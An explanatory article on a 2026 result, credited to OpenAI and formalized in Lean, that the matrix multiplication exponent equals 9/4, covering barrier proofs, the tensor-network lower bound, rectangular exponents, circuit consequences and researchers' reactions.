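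Weaker optimality proofs for square matrices had already appeared on GitHub on 7 and 10 October, within four days of OpenAI's release. According to Amanov and colleagues, these proofs use a function similar to F* and show that the analysis with spectral points is optimal. The operational barrier is stronger because it applies to any combination of the reductions and to all rectangular shapes.

### What a new reduction would have to violate

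F* also provides a test for new reductions. Adding a reduction from S to T to the list can get the method below 9/4 only if F*(T) > F*(S).

Several well-known results fail this test:

- Strassen's scheme of 1969 derives ⟨2,2,2⟩, whose value is about 4.757, from seven multiplications.
- His tensor from 1986, ⟨q,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,q,1⟩, has border rank at most q + 1 and the value (2q)^(3/4). The two numbers are closest for q = 3, where they are 4 and about 3.834.
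- He also showed that an n-by-n matrix product yields at least 3n²/4 independent multiplications. This is less than n^(9/4).

So none of these results can lower the bound, even in combination with the polynomial reductions.

Cutting polynomials into more pieces doesn't help either. Amanov and colleagues generalize tripling to any number of pieces, alternating between ordinary and swapped ones. For example, P(a,5b+2a−2) yields three copies of P(a,b) and two of P′(a,b). When a is at most b, the 4/3 power of F* is the same before and after the cut, as it is for tripling.

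A reduction that passes the test would have to produce a larger matrix product from a given polynomial product. The polynomial product P(10000,10000) has a value of 14,999.5. The product of a 100-by-100 matrix and a 100-by-40 matrix has volume 400,000 and a value of about 15,905, so reducing the polynomial product to this matrix product would violate the inequality. The leg lengths don't rule out this reduction, since the matrix product has legs of lengths 10,000, 4,000 and 4,000.

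Even such a reduction might not lead to a better bound, because another function could respect both it and the old rules and still have the value 2^(9/4) on ⟨2,2,2⟩.

### The question left open in October

F* has almost the same properties as a spectral point, except that it only has to respect the listed rules. A spectral point must respect every restriction between tensors, including those that nobody has found. Amanov and colleagues didn't know whether any spectral point has the same values as F* on the polynomial multiplication tensors and the matrix products.

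If one did, its value on ⟨2,2,2⟩ would be 2^(9/4). Every spectral point gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications, so ω would be at least 9/4. Together with the October theorem, this would make ω equal to 9/4.

A spectral point that agrees with F* would have to be of a different kind from those that researchers had constructed. For Strassen's support functionals, the base-2 logarithms of the values on ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩ always add up to 2. For F* each logarithm is 3/4, so they add up to 9/4. If the support functionals were the only spectral points, ω would be 2.

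An exact match between a bound and its barrier shows only that the method cannot give a better bound. With separation, for example, Strassen's tensor gives at best ω < 2.3212, but that was the limit of one family of tensors, and polynomial multiplication led to a smaller upper bound. There was still some reason to take 9/4 seriously as the exact value of ω, because F* is consistent with all the reductions in the October proof and with the extensions that Amanov and colleagues tried.

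When Amanov and colleagues finished their paper on 22 October, ω could still have been any number from 2 to 9/4.

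## The November proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page manuscript, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which proves that ω = 9/4 over every field. The proof rules out a lower exponent by any method, whereas Amanov and colleagues had ruled it out a month earlier only for the October method.

### A lower bound for every size of matrix

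According to Maier, the manuscript also proves that for every size n ≥ 2, such a program must use at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions in total, however many additions it uses.

Because ω = 9/4, any program without division needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. If the tensor for n-by-n matrix multiplication is a sum of r rank-one terms, then ω ≤ log r/log n, so r must be at least n^(9/4). A program with m multiplications and no divisions gives such a sum with at most 2m terms, so m must be at least n^(9/4)/2.

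The bound is weak for small matrices. For n = 2 it gives a minimum of three multiplications, whereas Strassen's scheme uses seven. The best earlier bound of this kind, by Markus Bläser, was about 2.5n². Both bounds are about 976,563 at n = 625. For n = 1,000,000 the new bound is about 15.8 trillion, compared with 2.5 trillion for Bläser's.

The lower bound on ω stayed at 2 until November 2026, because neither the constant factor in Bläser's bound nor the logarithmic factor in Raz's bound for restricted programs raises the exponent.

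### Why researchers expected 2

The 2024 paper *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* calls ω = 2 "popularly-conjectured". Part of the appeal was aesthetic. Caltech computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that he wanted the exponent to be 2 because that would be beautiful.

In 1994 Strassen made a more general conjecture, that for a large class of tensors with three legs of length n, the asymptotic rank is n, the lowest value it could have. The tensor ⟨2,2,2⟩ belongs to this class and has legs of length 4, so the conjecture implied an asymptotic rank of 4 and an exponent of 2. Huanyi Zhou points out that the November theorem refutes the conjecture. The theorem implies that the asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is 2^(9/4), or about 4.757, rather than 4.

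The known spectral points also suggested that ω was 2. At the start of November, *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* noted that ω would be 2 if the constructions known at the time gave all the spectral points of tensors with three legs.

### Networks that test for repeated words

The proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to shrink certain tensor networks below their proven minimum size.

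A tensor network consists of small tensors, called nodes, joined by wires. In this proof, each wire carries one bit and each node touches at most three wires. For example, a node can be an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c. This node is an array of eight cells, with a 1 in the four cells where c equals "a and b" and a 0 in the others. To evaluate a network, one fixes the input bits, multiplies the nodes' entries for each possible setting of the inner wires, and adds up the products.

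If every node is a gate of this kind, only one setting of the inner wires is consistent with the inputs, and the network computes the same thing as the circuit. The entries can also be other numbers, including negative ones, which lets terms cancel. A network may therefore need fewer nodes than a circuit for the same task.

The task is to test whether the words in a list are all distinct. One way is to sort the list and compare neighbors. Batcher's sorting network sorts n words with on the order of n(log n)² comparisons. Comparing two w-bit words takes on the order of w nodes, and the list has nw bits, so the test takes on the order of (log n)² nodes per input bit. When w is proportional to log n, that is on the order of w² nodes per bit.

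The contradiction needs a lower bound for the same task, which OpenAI proved using companion manuscripts released the same day. In Maier's account, the number of nodes per input bit must grow at least like a fixed power, η, of the word length. The power η is positive, but nobody has given an explicit value for it, according to Go Check Yourself, a project that audits computer-checked proofs.

The lower bound also holds when one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. The proof needs this stronger form because fast matrix multiplication often saves work only when several products are computed together. Schönhage's two products, for example, take less work to compute together than separately. A lower bound for a single list would not rule out a large batch needing much less work per list.

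The manuscript shows that one could use the assumed algorithm to compress a network for the distinctness test into one that needs less computation per input bit, and then repeat this step. Starting from the sorting-based network, enough repetitions would bring the computation per input bit below w^η. Since this is impossible, no matrix multiplication algorithm has an exponent below 9/4.

### Prices, distances and the tripod

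The number 9/4 comes from a geometric picture in which each leg of a tensor sits at a point in some space, and every tensor has a value that depends on where its legs are. Up to scaling, this value is the logarithm of a spectral point, so it adds under tensor products and never increases under a reduction.

A bit that two legs share has a weight equal to the distance between their points. These weights satisfy the triangle inequality because of the reductions. If x and y share a bit, and y and z share another, linking the two at y gives a bit that x and z share. The weight of a bit shared by x and z is therefore at most the sum of the other two weights.

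In the tensor ⟨2,2,2⟩, each pair of legs shares one index with two values. Its price is therefore the perimeter of the triangle formed by the three points. Two independent multiplications, x₁y₁z₁ + x₂y₂z₂, amount to one bit shared by all three legs. Call the price of this common bit h. Every spectral point has the value 2 on two independent multiplications, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so we divide all prices by h. The logarithm of the spectral point on ⟨2,2,2⟩ is then the perimeter divided by h, which gives

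ω ≥ perimeter / h

for every consistent system of prices.

This ratio is always at least 2, and by the October theorem it is at most 9/4.

Flat triangles of any shape give only ω ≥ 2, the lower end of the range. This follows from Zhou's formula for h in ordinary Euclidean space, which for three points equals half the perimeter. For example, an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2 has perimeter 6 and h = 3.

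The tripod is at the upper end. It consists of three arms of length 1 that meet at one point, with one leg of the tensor at each tip. The only way from one tip to another is through the center, so the tips are again at distance 2 from each other and the perimeter is again 6. The price of the common bit, however, is 8/3 instead of 3. The ratio is

6 / (8/3) = 9/4.

The three distances are the same as in the flat triangle, so the value of h for a bit shared by three legs depends on the shape of the space as well as the distances. Zhou reports that OpenAI's November manuscripts realize every spectral point in a space of nonpositive curvature, where triangles are at least as thin as flat ones. A tripod is as thin as a triangle can be, because any two of its sides run together until they reach the center. The October theorem requires h to be at least 8/3 for three points at distance 2 from each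 other, so this tripod has the smallest h allowed.

To prove the lower bound, these four numbers must be part of a consistent assignment of values to all tensors, in which no reduction raises the value. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would be a reduction that raises the value, since it would build matrix products from independent multiplications with a lower total value. According to Maier, most of the 111 pages derive the network compression from the geometric picture, using special "sphere tensors" as well as sorting and table lookup inside the networks.

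### How October led to November

The October theorem, extended to every field, gives ω ≤ 9/4, and the November lower bound gives ω ≥ 9/4, so ω = 9/4. The lower bound would have been a major result even if the best upper bound had still been 2.371177.

October also supplied the target, because 9/4 was both the best known upper bound and the provable limit of the method behind it.

The lower-bound argument, as Maier outlines it, uses tensor prices, the compression of networks and the distinctness bound. The outline doesn't include the polynomial construction or the function F*, with which Amanov and colleagues proved their barrier. Either could still play a smaller role, because a summary of such a long proof can omit a lemma. Zhou also distinguishes October's work from November's. The polynomial identities limit the values of every spectral point, but they don't produce a spectral point that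 reaches the limit. The November manuscripts construct one geometrically.

F* alone could not have proved the lower bound, because it respects only the reductions on a fixed list.

Amanov and colleagues left open whether some spectral point agrees with F* on matrix products and polynomial multiplication tensors. The November theorem settles part of this question. By Strassen's duality, some spectral point has the value 2^(9/4) on ⟨2,2,2⟩. The constraints behind the upper bound then force its logarithms on ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩ to be 3/4 each, as for F*. On the tripod, each logarithm is a distance of 2 divided by 8/3, the value assigned to the common bit. This spectral point therefore agrees with F* on every matrix product, but it remains open whether any such point also agrees with F* on the polynomial multiplication tensors.

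Before the November manuscripts came out, Zhou had been trying without success to construct spectral points that would prove ω > 2, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Once the manuscripts were out, he directed GPT-6.2 models to study their techniques, and the models quickly answered several of his earlier questions.

### What the Lean proof covers

OpenAI published a Lean proof that the matrix multiplication exponent equals 9/4 over every field. The formal statement concerns programs that use constants, inputs, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each operation counts as one step, and the outputs must equal the entries of the matrix product as polynomial identities. The exponent is the infimum of the achievable growth rates in the number of operations.

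OpenAI packaged the statement for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a Lean proof establishes exactly a given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself reported that it had rebuilt the proof's 592 modules using no library except Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. It then checked the result with two separate programs, one written in C++ and one in Rust, and both accepted all 95,910 declarations.

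The manuscript's theorem also allows division, which the Lean statement does not. A method that Strassen published in 1973 closes this gap. Choose values for the inputs at which no divisor in the program is zero, and describe each intermediate result by how it changes when the inputs move away from these values. Keep a constant part u₀, a linear part u₁ and a quadratic part u₂, and discard everything of higher degree. For a product of u and v, the quadratic part is

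u₀v₂ + u₁v₁ + u₂v₀.

Only u₁v₁ is a product of two expressions that contain inputs, since u₀ and v₀ are constants. For a quotient w = u/v, we have u = wv, so

w₂ = (u₂ − w₀v₂ − w₁v₁)/v₀.

This also contains only one such product, w₁v₁, so each multiplication or division in the original program becomes one multiplication of linear expressions. The quadratic parts of the outputs are again the entries of a matrix product.

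A finite field may have no inputs at which all the divisors are nonzero, but one can then carry out the argument in a larger field containing it, where the lower bound also holds. The method does not increase the number m of multiplications and divisions, so it preserves the bound n^(9/4)/2 as well as the exponent. Maier notes that the Lean proof covers neither division nor this exact constant, but both follow from the formalized theorem by these classical arguments.

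### Rectangular exponents

The bounds that Uznański proved for rectangular matrices in October are also exact. Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved the matching lower bounds in a November manuscript, *The exponents for rectangular matrix multiplication are also tight*, using the same geometric approach. OpenAI's Lean proof covers related exact statements for rectangular matrices.

For a ≥ b ≥ c > 0, Zhou writes the exponent of multiplying an n^a-by-n^b matrix by an n^b-by-n^c matrix as

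a + b + ((a + b)c − ab)²/(4abc),

where the last term counts as zero if (a + b)c is at most ab. The largest of the three matrices has n^(a+b) entries, so the last term is the excess over the cost of reading or writing that matrix. For square matrices it is 1/4. For an n-by-n^0.8 matrix times an n^0.8-by-n matrix it is 0.1125.

The tripod for such a shape has unequal arms. When the inner dimension is n^0.8, the arm lengths are in the ratio 3:3:5. If the common bit has value 1, the distances between the tips at the best spectral point are 39/64, 13/16 and 13/16. Multiplying the first distance by 0.8 and adding the other two gives 2.1125.

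The formula also shows that the dual exponent α is exactly 1/2. This is the largest κ for which multiplying an n-by-n^κ matrix by an n^κ-by-n matrix has exponent 2. For any fixed κ above 1/2, the number of operations therefore exceeds n² by a factor of at least some fixed power of n. The earliest bound in *Dual matrix multiplication exponent*, an online record of the known bounds, is Coppersmith's 1982 proof that α is at least 0.172. By August 2026 the lower bound was 0.321334, and *Push the dual matrix multiplication exponent above alpha >= 0.321334*, an entry in a list of open problems, gave no upper bound except the trivial α ≤ 1.

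### The asymptotic spectrum after the theorem

Strassen proved that the values of all spectral points on ⟨2,2,2⟩ form an interval from 4 to 2^ω. The November proof shows that the right end is 2^(9/4). In their paper on connectedness, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam had described a new kind of reduction that might have given ω < 9/4. The lower bound of 9/4 rules that out, but the reduction could still improve bounds for other tensors.

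Zhou determined all possible values of spectral points on matrix products. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ again be the logarithms of a spectral point's values on ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩, and write each as the squared cosine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Uznański had shown that the angles add up to at least 90 degrees, and Strassen that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ is at least 2. Zhou proved that, over every field, every triple satisfying both conditions comes from a spectral point.

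Matrix multiplication is easier than the hardest computations for tensors of its size. Its tensor has legs of length n² and asymptotic rank n^(9/4), which is the leg length to the power 9/8, or 1.125. Among all tensors with three legs, the largest possible power is between 2/√3, about 1.155, and 1.195. The lower bound comes from the flat equilateral triangle, which doesn't help with matrix multiplication but does help with other tensors.

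The tensor for k vertices, all joined to each other, has exponent exactly k²/4. The upper bound was already known from October. For five vertices, the exponent is 6.25, while the simplest lower bound, found by splitting the vertices into two groups and counting the edges between them, is 6. *The Asymptotic Rank of the Five-Cycle Tensor* (2026) covers a ring of five vertices, for which Zhou lists the exact exponent 4 + 1/12. Its author credits GPT-6 Astra with help on the proofs and Claude Opus 5.5 with help on the writing.

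The value of ω also yields lower bounds for other computations. *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) gives the example of a sum of products of entries from four n-by-n-by-n arrays, in which every two arrays share one index. When n = q², a suitable choice of zeros and ones for the fourth array gives each pair of the other three an additional shared index of size q. The two indices shared by each pair then have nq = q³ possible combinations of values, and the sum becomes the trace of a product ABC of three q³-by-q³ matrices.

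Computing the trace is about as hard as computing a matrix product, even though the trace is a single number. Walter Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that a program for one polynomial can be converted into one that also computes all its partial derivatives, with only a constant factor more operations. The derivatives of the trace with respect to the entries of C are the entries of AB. The original sum therefore takes at least about q^(3·9/4) = n^(27/8) operations. This raises the lower bound on its exponent to 3.375 from 3, which came from the n³ entries in each array and was the best known before November.

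### A lower bound for Boolean circuits

The distinctness bound turned out to be important in its own right because it also applies to Boolean circuits. A two-input gate touches three bits, as in the AND example, and so does a node that copies one bit to two wires. Any Boolean circuit can therefore be converted into a network of the kind used in the proof with at most a constant factor more nodes.

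A circuit that tests whether n words are all distinct, where each word has a constant multiple of log n bits, needs at least about n·(log n)^(1+η) gates. The input has about n log n bits, so the number of gates grows faster than the input. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), all earlier circuit lower bounds for problems of this kind were linear. Two outside mathematicians noticed this consequence of OpenAI's manuscript after it was published. One was Daniel Weis, whose own manuscript on it is dated 25 November, one day after the release.

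OpenAI's Lean proof covers networks but not general Boolean circuits. Go Check Yourself has since formalized the translation from circuits to networks. It also proved in Lean that, for every word length, there are polynomial-size networks for the distinctness test, so the lower bound isn't vacuous.

### Reactions

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote about the result the next day in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026). He was shocked by the answer, especially that ω is a rational number, but more shocked that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 at all. He had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

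Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω = 2. He was skeptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a larger value either, and he now feels vindicated.

Aaronson assumes that proofs published by OpenAI or Anthropic are correct unless he learns otherwise, because both companies have repeatedly backed up their results with Lean proofs. He expects that some of the published proofs may take years to understand. He was also struck by another OpenAI manuscript from the same day, which proves that the number of linear gates needed to compute the Fourier transform of N numbers grows like N·(log N)^(1/2), up to an arbitrarily small change in the power of the logarithm. The upper and lower bounds again match. The classic algorithm from the 1960s uses on the order of N log N gates.

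The theorem explains little about why decades of work stalled near 2.37, because the true value is about 0.12 lower. Maier suggests that it would explain the stall, since the true value is not 2, but the limits that Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved for the laser method in 2014 are a better explanation. He adds, more convincingly, that many graph and linear algebra algorithms have running times stated in terms of ω, and that these bounds now have definite values. Other approaches to those problems could still be faster.
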